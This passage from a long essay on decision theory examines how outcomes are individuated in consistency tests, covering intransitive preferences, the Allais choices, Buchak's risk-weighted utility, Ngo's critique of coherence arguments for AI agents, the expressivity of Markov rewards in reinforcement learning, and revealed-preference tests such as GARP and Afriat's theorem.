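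Filipović replies that the separate theory of representation will face Broome's problem again. If the agent's own interests decide which differences are relevant, Herb can count owning Fiat shares as a different outcome depending on what they are listed beside, because he cares very much about that. The same interests then determine what the outcomes are and also rank them, so the two will hardly ever conflict. Filipović calls this double evaluation. Banning descriptions that merely mention the alternative doesn't help, because Herb could say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and that this only occurs to him when both are on offer. If something other than the agent's interests decides, the theory of representation has to specify which concerns are legitimate. It then needs substantive views about cowardice,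 which probably vary from one setting to another.

Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism could still succeed at the earlier stage. He has shown that the axioms alone don't refute the moderate Humean, but his argument also implies that violating the axioms alone is never enough to show that someone is irrational.

Filipović would identify outcomes with things that people can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Staying home is then one outcome. A hundred dollars stolen and a hundred dollars received as a gift are still two, because the difference between them doesn't depend on what else was on offer. Transitivity then rules out many preferences, including Maurice's, which Filipović still finds reasonable. If all three plans are acceptable to Maurice, he can simply take the first one that comes up. Filipović concludes that transitivity isn't a universal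 requirement of rationality. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) also argues that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases. The proposal keeps transitivity from being empty, but it makes a large concession, since people can violate the axiom and still be rational.

### The last apple

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple. He takes one if there are two in the basket, but if only one is left, he politely takes nothing. No utility function over "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" makes both choices uniquely best, because it would have to rank the same apple both above and below "nothing".

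Broome's rule handles this case fairly easily, because taking the last apple deprives somebody else, which is a respectable reason to think it worse. The guest also passes Dreier's test if he would rather take an apple and leave one than take nothing, and would rather take nothing than empty the basket. And unlike Maurice's two evenings at home, the two ways of taking an apple have visibly different results, since only one leaves an apple in the basket.

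Mamou gives a version in which the choices form a cycle. A friend lets you choose between two desserts and eats the other one. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. The natural repair is to include who eats what in each outcome. "I eat the big apple and my friend eats the orange" is then a different outcome from "I eat the big apple and my friend eats the small one." There are six such outcomes, and each appears in exactly one of your three choices. This sensible description therefore splits the desserts as finely as the scheme used to excuse Herb.

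The friend could set up other choices between the same six outcomes. With all three fruits in the kitchen, she could ask whether you would rather have the small apple while she has the orange, or the big apple while she has the small one. Your answers to such questions could form a circle. But nobody can offer Maurice a choice between going mountaineering and staying home having turned down Rome. So transitivity becomes empty when the description of an outcome refers to the rejected alternative, which ties each outcome to a single choice, but a detailed description doesn't by itself make transitivity empty.

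Even this description may be wrong. You might gladly eat the big apple if your friend handed it to you, but refuse to take it yourself. In that case you care about how the fruit was shared out as well as who eats what, so six outcomes aren't enough.

### Regret in the Allais choices

The usual way to reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility is to say that getting nothing is worse if you could have had $2,400 for certain, because you will regret turning it down.

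To see how much regret this takes, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility and let the regret cost $k$. The first gamble is worth

$$0.33 \times 2500 + 0.66 \times 2400 - 0.01k = 2409 - 0.01k$$

so the certain $2,400 is better if $k$ is more than 900. In the second choice nobody turns down a certainty, so there is no regret, and a 33 percent chance of $2,500 beats a 34 percent chance of $2,400 by 825 to 816. Somebody who would pay over $900 to avoid that regret maximizes expected utility in both choices.

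But it has to be the right kind of regret. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents such choices by having a number from 1 to 100 determine what each option pays. With the amounts used here, the payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: certain money | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
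| Second choice: 34 winning tickets | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice: 33 winning tickets | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Suppose people regret getting nothing whenever the other option would have paid on the ticket drawn. Ticket 1 then causes the same regret in both choices, so the second gamble also loses $0.01k$. Anyone whose regret is strong enough to make them take the certain money should therefore also prefer the 34 winning tickets, and the contradiction returns. Avoiding it requires assuming a special regret about having turned down a certainty. Broome's rule leaves open whether it is reasonable to mind that more than losing on the same ticket in the second choice.

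Some people may also make the Allais choices without expecting to regret anything. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is meant to cover them. It lets people give extra weight to the worse possibilities in a gamble because they care about risk itself. For a gamble whose outcomes have utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le u_3$, its value is

$$u_1 + r(p_2+p_3)(u_2-u_1) + r(p_3)(u_3-u_2)$$

The function $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is Rhoda, for whom $r(p)=p^2$. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth only 25 to her. Suppose $2,400 has a utility of 10 and $2,500 a utility of 11. She then values the first two options at 10 and about 9.91, and the second two at about 1.16 and 1.20, so she makes both Allais choices.

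Richard Pettigrew argued in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) and a later article that expected utility theory can accommodate Rhoda if we redescribe her outcomes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak posed a dilemma for this strategy. If outcomes are as fine-grained as possible and their utilities are unrestricted, we can attribute any probabilities to Rhoda, and almost any utilities. But Buchak thought that restricting the utilities enough to prevent this would leave no consistent assignment.

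Pettigrew found one. He pairs each outcome with the gamble it belongs to, works out how much the outcome contributes to Rhoda's valuation of the gamble, and divides by the outcome's probability. Take a gamble with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Rhoda values it at 4.14. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected value is

$$0.3 \times 5.1 + 0.3 \times 5.5 + 0.4 \times 2.4 = 4.14$$

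Buchak had considered a similar method, which failed when two outcomes in a gamble were equally good. Suppose the middle outcome is split into two, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and a utility of 5 each. If the likelier one comes first in the ordering, its new utility is 6 and the other's is 4.5. If it comes second, its new utility is 5 and the other's is 6.5. There is no reason to prefer either order. Pettigrew therefore treats equally good outcomes together. Together they contribute 1.65 in either order, and dividing that by their total probability of 0.3 gives each a new utility of 5.5.

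Buchak grants that this answers her original objection, but she finds the new utilities very strange. The best outcome in the gamble has the lowest new utility. Worse, the ranking depends on where we put the zero of the old scale, which is supposed to be arbitrary. She shows this by subtracting 3 from the original utilities, and then 5.

| Original utilities | New utilities | New ranking, best first |
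|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | best, middle, worst |

All three rows represent the same preferences between gambles, so if there is a fact about which of these fine-grained outcomes Rhoda likes best, the new utilities can't measure it. Pettigrew's redescription reproduces her choices, which is enough on the behavioral reading of utility. On the mental reading, Buchak's case is much stronger, because the new numbers mix how much Rhoda likes an outcome with how she feels about risk, and correspond to neither.

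### Everything the agent cares about

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson defines a final outcome as including everything the agent cares about. By this definition, Maurice's two ways of staying home are different outcomes if he minds being a coward, and Herb's two kinds of Fiat share seem to be different outcomes too. But Gustafsson also has a rule, which Schwarz quotes alongside Broome's, that we should treat x and y as the same outcome if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting x for sure and getting y for sure. If rationality requires Herb to be indifferent between his two kinds of share, the rule counts them as one outcome, even though he cares about the difference. The definition and the rule agree only for people who don't care about any difference that rationality requires them to ignore.

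Maurice can apply the definition to his own holidays by asking himself what he minds. An observer who has only Maurice's choices needs part of his utility function to list the outcomes, because knowing that Maurice cares about the difference between $H_R$ and $H_M$ means knowing that they have different utilities for him. But the observer also needs the list of outcomes to infer the utility function.

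The observer could list every difference between outcomes, but then none of Maurice's choices could count as inconsistent. With a shorter list, a circle in his choices might mean that he is inconsistent or that the list left something out. Mamou likewise points out that unless we assume a description is complete, we can always attribute an apparent inconsistency to the description rather than to the agent.

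Sometimes an experiment can settle what belongs on the list. An experimenter can test whether a player cares about the colors of the balls by offering the same prize with a red ball or a blue one and seeing whether the player will give up a little money to get the red. This doesn't work for Maurice, because nobody can offer him a choice between $H_R$ and $H_M$. Gustafsson's rule compares getting $H_R$ for sure with getting $H_M$ for sure, which is one of Dreier's non-practical comparisons.

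The observer can still look at Maurice's other choices. According to Mamou, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people are moved by the properties of their options, not by the options as such. Cowardice is a property that many options share. If it keeps Maurice from staying home, it should also make him reluctant to back out of a parachute jump or to keep quiet when a bully picks on a colleague. An observer can make that prediction before seeing what he does. Herb's dislike of Fiat beside Volkswagen leads to no such prediction, since it concerns only that pair of shares. If Maurice backs out of the parachute jump without hesitation, cowardice is probably not what distinguishes his two ways of staying home.

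## Utility over states and utility over whole histories

To test whether Maurice is consistent, an observer has to decide which differences between his holidays to count. If an agent acts over a long period, the observer also has to decide whether an outcome is the state of the world at one moment or its whole history. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that both choices cause problems.

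Ngo was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, who had argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't apply directly to this claim, which is about what observers will see an agent do over time. The axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single time, between lotteries it may never face. Ngo considered two ways of extending them.

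If outcomes are states, an agent is coherent if every state can be given a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total. A state's total is its own value plus the expected total from acting optimally afterward. If outcomes are whole histories, an agent is coherent if some utility function over histories makes each of its choices the best available. Shah's construction shows that such a function always exists, so no observed choices can be incoherent by this definition.

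### A round trip for $150

In Ngo's example, an agent in San Francisco pays $50 to go to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It could have stayed put each time. Suppose that outcomes are states and that each dollar is worth one unit. Let $V_F$, $V_J$ and $V_B$ be the totals for being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, leaving money aside. The three choices imply

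$$V_J-50\ge V_F,\qquad V_B-50\ge V_J,\qquad V_F-50\ge V_B$$

Adding these and canceling leaves $-150\ge 0$, so no values for the three cities fit the agent's behavior.

If outcomes are histories, the agent may like round trips. A day that passes through all three cities and costs $150 can have a higher utility than a day at home. Yudkowsky used this kind of trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky can't have had histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires outcomes to be states. Anyone who expects advanced AI systems to have preferences over states needs a separate argument, for example about how people train them.

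The inequalities also assume that the agent's values stay fixed during the trip, which no coherence theorem requires either. Blackmail or brain damage could change them. Ngo was willing to grant this assumption for very capable agents, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more reason it has to keep its wants from changing.

### Aims that no snapshot records

If outcomes are states, coherence rules out some behavior, but utility functions over states also exclude ordinary aims. Suppose an author wants to write a book that will find a reader in each of the next thousand years. No single state of the world determines whether the author succeeded, because by the end the record of some earlier year may be missing or forged. Shah suggested another case to Ngo, in which a musician wants to play a great song in full and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while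 falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that almost everyone cares about duties or virtues to some extent, and that people who do usually have preferences over histories.

One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so the present state of the universe in principle contains its whole past. Ngo replies that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. And if every state contains its whole past, a utility function over states can rationalize any behavior that one over histories can, so coherence again rules out no behavior.

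A more modest repair is to add a record of the past to the state. For the song, the state only needs to include how much the musician has played. Reward machines are finite devices that work this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into one that depends only on the present. In its mining example, an agent that reaches a marketplace gets a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The marketplace is the same in both cases, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected.

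### States that never recur

Ngo's third point is that even plain states don't repeat. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. If we call this new state $F'$, the last inequality becomes $V_{F'}-50\ge V_B$, and the three inequalities together imply only that $F'$ is worth at least 150 more than $F$. So if we take states literally, coherence is as empty a requirement for preferences over states as it is for preferences over histories.

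People usually ignore details like memories when they judge whether behavior is consistent. If somebody refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, most of us would call that inconsistent, even though they now have a memory of refusing that they wouldn't have if they had accepted at first. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. Memories sometimes ought to count, because an agent that leaves a good place for a bad one and comes back, just to gain information, would look incoherent if we ignored what it had learned.

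We can test the traveler's coherence only relative to features we have chosen. The trip is incoherent if we count only the city and the money, but not if we also count whether the traveler has seen all three cities that day. Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim has content only if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, leaving out those that extend over time, and that the standard coherence arguments then no longer apply. Ngo preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. I think Ngo goes too far in saying that the coherence arguments no longer apply. The axioms do apply once somebody fixes the features, though they don't determine which features an agent will care about.

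In a note added to the post, Ngo doubted that the two definitions are useful but stood by the post's general argument. There is good reason to doubt them, because they are two ends of a scale. Each record of the past that we add to a state makes it more like a history. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out what happens at several points in between.

### Rewards for the current state and action

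In reinforcement learning, a state usually describes only a small part of the universe, such as a robot's position on a grid, which can recur. A *Markov reward* is a number that depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called discounting.

The twitching robot's spring always pulls its arm back to the middle, so if the state is the arm's position, the robot is in the same state before every jerk. A Markov reward then consists of two numbers, one for jerking left and one for jerking right. If they differ, always jerking in the direction with the higher number is best, and if they are equal, all policies are equally good. No Markov reward therefore makes alternating jerks uniquely best, but some utility function over histories does. More generally, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024)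 points out that for every Markov reward, some policy that ignores the past is optimal.

A *stationary* policy gives one action for each state, however the agent got there. Applying the earlier function with penalties to states instead of histories makes any given deterministic stationary policy the only one that is best from every state.

If we compare policies only from the starting state, some can tie under every reward function. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that never reaches one of its two states. Policies that differ only in that state get the same total reward, whatever the reward function. These policies produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent has no preference between identical histories, so they don't see the tie as a defect of rewards.

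Because single policies are so easy to express, Abel and colleagues looked at sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of histories. They proved that for each of the three there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their main example, slightly adapted, has a robot that jerks once in room A, then once in room B, and stops. The acceptable policies are the two that jerk in opposite directions. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for left and right in room A, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ those in room B. Whatever these numbers are,

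$$(a_L+b_R)+(a_R+b_L)=(a_L+b_L)+(a_R+b_R)$$

The left side is the total score of the acceptable policies, and the right side is the total score of the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it shrinks $b_L$ and $b_R$ by the same factor.

| Acceptable policies | Can a Markov reward make exactly these optimal? | Can it rank all of these above the rest? |
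|---|---|---|
| Left in A, right in B | Yes | Yes |
| Left in A, either way in B | Yes | Yes |
| Anything except right in both | No | Yes |
| Opposite directions | No | No |

In the third row, a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right gives a score of 2 for going left in both rooms, 1 for the mixed policies and 0 for going right in both. But the first three policies can be equal only if left and right earn the same reward in each room, and then going right in both rooms ties with them.

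Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

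Bowling and colleagues traced the problem to the agent's preferences. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough, because one can define each reward as the change in the utility of the history so far. Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If $t$ is a first step, and $A$ and $B$ are two ways to continue, the axiom amounts to

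$$u(t\text{ then }A)-u(t\text{ then }B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. A past event can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse the difference or create one. In the robot's two rooms, jerking left in A makes right better in B, and jerking right in A makes left better, so the preference reverses. The musician violates the axiom too if the last note is worth nothing to her on its own but a great deal after the rest of the song.

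Shakerinava and colleagues use a similar axiom in their work on catastrophes. It requires that past events either leave the agent's preferences about the future unchanged or make the agent indifferent to everything that follows. If the agent also violates continuity, each reward becomes a list of numbers compared in order, so later numbers only break ties. In their example, the agent passes up a large reward when the route to it is riskier than the alternative, but pursues it when both routes are equally safe.

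### Rewards for states alone

The answer for single policies changes if rewards can't depend on actions. A Markov reward on states and actions rationalizes Ngo's traveler by assigning 0 to moving on to the next city and −1 to staying put. A reward for being in a city can't rationalize the traveler, because the three inequalities still contradict each other. Even if travel were free, the round trip could only tie with staying at home. The states definition therefore rules out the traveler's behavior because it gives no value to the agent's own moves. Ignoring the past isn't enough to rule it out, since the Markov reward on states and actions also ignores the past.

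Rewards for changes of state can also lead an agent to go in circles. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a runner who rewards herself for every improvement on the previous day's time. She can collect the most reward by alternately improving and slipping back. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out a solution in 1999, which is to penalize slipping back as well, so that each reward is the difference between two values of a single quantity. Without discounting, these differences add up to zero around any loop.

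Another of Abel and colleagues' examples shows that leaving actions out of the reward limits the behavior it can explain. An agent has two states, X and Y, and two buttons. Its policy is to press button 1 in X and button 2 in Y. If button 1 keeps it where it is and button 2 moves it to the other state, the agent settles in X, and a reward of 1 for X and −1 for Y makes its policy optimal. If we swap what the buttons do, the same policy makes the agent settle in Y, which requires the opposite reward, so no single reward on states works in both cases.

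A reward of 0 for the presses the policy prescribes and −1 for the others works for both, but only because it encodes the policy. A reward for being in X implies that the agent will press different buttons after we swap the wiring, and we can check whether it does.

### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly, as well as make the right one optimal, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. They proved that when a task combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the task's ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one reward absolute priority, maximizing the smallest reward, and maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another.

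Suppose a zookeeper feeds one of two animals each day for ten days and wants to maximize the smaller of their expected numbers of meals. That number is 0 if the zookeeper always feeds the same animal, and 5 if the zookeeper tosses a coin each day. Under any single Markov reward, the coin toss scores the average of the two policies that always feed the same animal, so it can't score higher than both.

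Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for risk. Somebody might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that if each reward counts at least half as much as one a step earlier, no Markov reward can apply such a function to the totals of all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the current state may not record. The limit can disappear in tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one route and therefore records what the agent has collected.

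They also consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". This instruction is about what the agent could do, whether or not it ever goes back. In a known environment, one can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them, but no Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. Utility over histories doesn't solve this by itself, since a record of what happened may not show what else was possible.

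An objective with several rewards can express more than one with a single reward. For the robot's two rooms, we could count left jerks and right jerks separately and require at least one of each, which only the two acceptable policies satisfy. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterizes it, so with enough separate rewards this kind of task description excludes none of these sets either.

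*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify objectives by the orderings of policies they can express. In many pairs, each can express tasks that the other can't. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", are one such pair. Utility over histories isn't the most expressive option, because it can't rank a coin toss between two final actions above both actions. A direct ranking of policies can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most general options are impractical to optimize.

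### From whole histories to a few features

The table below orders the choices of outcomes from least to most restrictive. It counts only strict preferences, since a constant utility function makes all outcomes tie. An agent that looks incoherent in one row may be coherent in a higher one, as the musician is once the state includes what she has already played.

| What the utility function may depend on | What this rules out |
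|---|---|
| The whole history | No deterministic policy, only a strict preference for randomizing |
| A full snapshot of the world | Caring about a past that left no trace, but in practice no observed choices, since snapshots don't recur |
| A recurring state, the action and a limited memory | Patterns that need more memory, such as jerking left and right forever according to the binary digits of pi |
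| A recurring state and the action | Acting differently in the same state because of the past, but no deterministic stationary policy |
| A recurring state alone | Also paying to travel in a circle, or preferring one of two actions that lead to the same state |
| A few features of the state | Also preferring one state to another that has the same features |
| A weighted sum of those features | Also an exchange rate between features that varies from place to place |

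## How much a consistency test can rule out once the features are fixed

Economists who study shopping fix the features of an outcome before they see any choices. The features are quantities of known goods, such as apples and cartons of milk, and a list of these quantities is called a *bundle*. Two purchases of the same bundle are the same outcome, whatever the shopper turned down or bought the day before. Economists also assume that a shopper always prefers to have more of one good and no less of any other. Under these assumptions, some patterns of purchases maximize no utility function. Economists can calculate what share of possible patterns these make up, and the share depends heavily on the number of goods.

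### Two shopping trips

On Monday, apples cost $1 each and milk costs $2 a carton, and a shopper buys one apple and two cartons. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and milk costs $1, and the shopper buys two apples and one carton. Each trip costs $5. The numbers come from Varian's *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (1988).

Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $4 on Monday, so the shopper could have bought it and spent the remaining dollar on a third apple. Likewise, Monday's bundle would have cost $4 on Tuesday, which would have left a dollar for a third carton. Writing apples first and milk second, a utility function that rationalizes both trips must satisfy

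$$u(1,2)\ge u(3,1)>u(2,1)\ge u(1,3)>u(1,2)$$

The "$\ge$" signs come from the shopper's choices, and the "$>$" signs come from the assumption that more is better. Since $u(1,2)$ can't be greater than itself, no such function exists.

The assumption that more is better also excludes constant utility functions, as Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Krishnamurthy also requires at least two goods, because with only one, a shopper who spends the whole budget always gets as much of it as possible and so always passes the test.

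The general condition for any number of trips is the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP. Let $p_t$ be the prices on day $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle the shopper buys, so that $p_t\cdot x_t$ is what the shopper spends. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more that day,

$$p_t\cdot x_s\le p_t\cdot x_t$$

then the purchase directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. Such preferences can also form chains, from $x_t$ to $x_s$ to $x_r$ and so on. GARP requires that if the purchases reveal a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$, directly or through a chain, then $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ on the day the shopper bought $x_s$.

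Economists usually measure how bad a violation is with Afriat's efficiency index. This is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied while keeping the purchases consistent. For the two trips it is 0.8, because each time the shopper spent $5 when $4 would have bought the other bundle.

### Afriat's theorem

If a shopper maximizes an increasing utility function, the purchases satisfy GARP. The converse is harder to prove and comes from a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) states the theorem as a set of conditions that are equivalent for any finite list of purchases.

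1. Some non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases. (Non-satiated means that near every bundle there is another that the shopper likes better.)
2. Some continuous, concave and increasing utility function rationalizes them.
3. The purchases satisfy GARP.
4. There are numbers $U_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$, one of each for every purchase, such that for all pairs of purchases

$$U_s-U_t\le\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

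Here $U_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on day $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the utility of an extra dollar to the shopper that day. The inequality limits how much better $x_s$ can be than $x_t$. If $x_s$ would have cost two dollars more on day $t$, its utility can be higher by at most $2\lambda_t$, and if it would have cost less, its utility has to be lower.

For the two trips, with $M$ for Monday and $T$ for Tuesday, the inequalities are

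$$U_T-U_M\le-\lambda_M,\qquad U_M-U_T\le-\lambda_T$$

Adding them gives $0\le-(\lambda_M+\lambda_T)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

Now suppose the shopper had bought more of whatever was cheap, with three apples and one carton on Monday, and one apple and three cartons on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost $7 on the other day, so neither purchase reveals a preference over the other. The inequalities hold if both $U$s are 0 and both $\lambda$s are 1. Afriat's method then turns these numbers into a utility function of apples $a$ and milk $m$:

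$$u(a,m)=\min(a+2m-5,\;2a+m-5)$$

Both bundles score 0. Nothing the shopper could afford on either day scores higher, because $a+2m$ was at most 5 on Monday and $2a+m$ was at most 5 on Tuesday.

The theorem also shows that if any non-satiated function fits the purchases, then a continuous and concave one does too (concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less). So no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets could refute continuity or concavity. The test can rule out some behavior because it fixes the list of goods and assumes that more is better.

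### Adding the day to the bundle

The violation disappears if we relabel the goods by day of purchase, so that Monday apples, Monday milk, Tuesday apples and Tuesday milk are four different goods. Nobody could buy Tuesday's goods on Monday or Monday's goods on Tuesday, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one day's bundle over the other's. The relabeling would work whatever the shopper had bought, just as Herb could excuse any circle of share purchases by naming the alternative.

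Varian proved a more general version. He added one variable to the record of each purchase, with no observed price and a different value every time. If the utility function may depend on this variable, utility maximization puts no restriction on the purchases. In the proof, he treats the variable as a good and assigns it prices high enough to outweigh everything else. For the two trips, we can count the date as 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, and let each unit of date cost $2 on Monday. Monday's purchase then costs $5 + $2 = $7. Tuesday's would have cost $4 + $4 = $8 on Monday, so the shopper couldn't have afforded it.

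If the variable takes the same value on several trips, GARP still applies within that group of trips. For example, if the variable is household size, a family's tastes may change when a child is born, but its purchases before the birth have to be consistent with one another.

Varian also considered the case in which the price of the extra good is known but the quantity is missing. Again, any set of purchases is consistent. In *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, van Bruggen (2016) used a counterexample of three purchases to show that the original proof was faulty. The theorem is still true, and van Bruggen supplied a new proof.

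Even given these results, some explanations are better than others, because we can measure how much the extra variable has to matter. In the example, any Monday price for the date above $1 removes the violation, and no lower price does. So explaining the two trips by the date requires believing that it was worth more than $1 to someone with $5 to spend. Varian suggested measuring how serious a violation is by this minimum price. The regret that could explain the Allais choices also had a minimum price, just over $900. Judging a redescription by this minimum seems better than asking only whether the redescription is possible.

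The researcher always leaves something unrecorded, such as what the shopper plans to buy next year. Varian concluded that the usual consistency tests really test whether people's tastes for the recorded goods are separate from everything else they care about.

### What a pass is worth

When a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, it is hard to know whether this is a success for economic theory or whether almost any purchases would have passed, according to Beatty and Crawford's *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). They use a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, called the *area*, which is the share of all possible choices that pass the test, given the shopper's budgets.

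Assume that the shopper spends exactly $5 on each of the two trips. The purchases violate GARP only if more than two thirds of the money goes to milk on Monday, when milk is expensive, and more than two thirds goes to apples on Tuesday, when apples are expensive. A third of the possible ways to divide the money satisfy each condition, so one ninth of the possible pairs of choices violate GARP, and the area is 8/9. The hypothesis rules out only that ninth, even with the goods fixed and more assumed to be always better.

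With more trips the number of possible circles grows quickly, so researchers estimate the area by simulation. Bronars (1987) introduced the standard method in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. The method simulates shoppers who divide their money at random, with every division equally likely, and counts how many violate GARP. The area is one minus the share that violates it.

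Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, applied Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner at varying rates of exchange. In the other, they chose between gambles in which a larger prize meant a smaller chance of winning. The last column shows the share of real people who pass minus the area, a measure Selten recommended.

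| Experiment | Random choosers who pass | People who pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money | 25% | 91% | 66 points |
| Choosing gambles | 9% | 56% | 47 points |

Both differences are large, so people in these experiments were far more consistent than random choosers. If outcomes were whole histories, every person and every random chooser would pass, and the difference would be zero.

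How much the test can rule out depends on where the budgets cross. If everything the shopper could buy on one day was also affordable on another, with money to spare, no pair of choices from those two days can violate GARP. Andreoni and colleagues point out that this is a common problem with annual data, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

They also criticize the comparison with random choice. Real people's choices aren't spread evenly over their budgets, so a test that random choosers often fail can be weak for real people if the budgets cross away from the bundles people want. They propose building artificial subjects instead, by combining one real person's choice on one budget with another person's choice on a different budget. In an example with two people and two budgets, about 12 percent of random choosers violate GARP, while the figure for artificial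 subjects is either 25 percent or zero, depending on where the real choices lie. Selten's area therefore measures a property of the budgets, and the test may be more or less demanding for the people who actually take it.

### Why more goods make the test weaker

Crawford and Tian (2026) proved in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that consistency eventually gets easier as the number of goods grows, even though the shopper has more tradeoffs to keep track of. In their example with two budgets and two goods, the share of possible choices that pass the test is 40/49, or about 0.82. With a third good, it rises to about 0.95.

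Their theorem holds the number of purchases fixed at $T$ and increases the number of goods $K$. It assumes that no good's price changes by an unlimited factor between one purchase and another, and that price changes continue to differ across goods as the list gets longer. The area then satisfies

$$A_K\ge1-C_T\,e^{-c_1K}$$

where $C_T$ is the number of circles that $T$ purchases could form and $c_1$ is a positive constant. For two purchases $C_T$ is 1, and for ten it is about a million. Neither constant depends on the number of goods, so the share of possible choices that violates GARP shrinks exponentially toward zero.

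To see why, suppose the shop sells several kinds of apple, each at $1 on Monday and $2 on Tuesday, and equally many kinds of milk, each at $2 on Monday and $1 on Tuesday. The shopper still violates GARP only by spending more than two thirds of the money on milk on Monday and more than two thirds on apples on Tuesday. But if the shopper divides the money at random over many goods, about half will usually go to apples and half to milk. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins. Two tosses often give all heads, but twenty tosses rarely give even two thirds heads, because far more sequences are nearly balanced.

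| Number of goods | Divisions with over two thirds on the dearer kinds | Pairs of choices that violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

The general proof shows that every circle of purchases contains at least one step that requires lopsided spending like this. With prices measured as fractions of each day's budget, each good's price ends where it started, so the ratios between its successive prices around the circle multiply to 1. If the ratios differ from good to good, averaging them over the goods at each step gives numbers that multiply to more than 1, so at least one of these averages is above 1.

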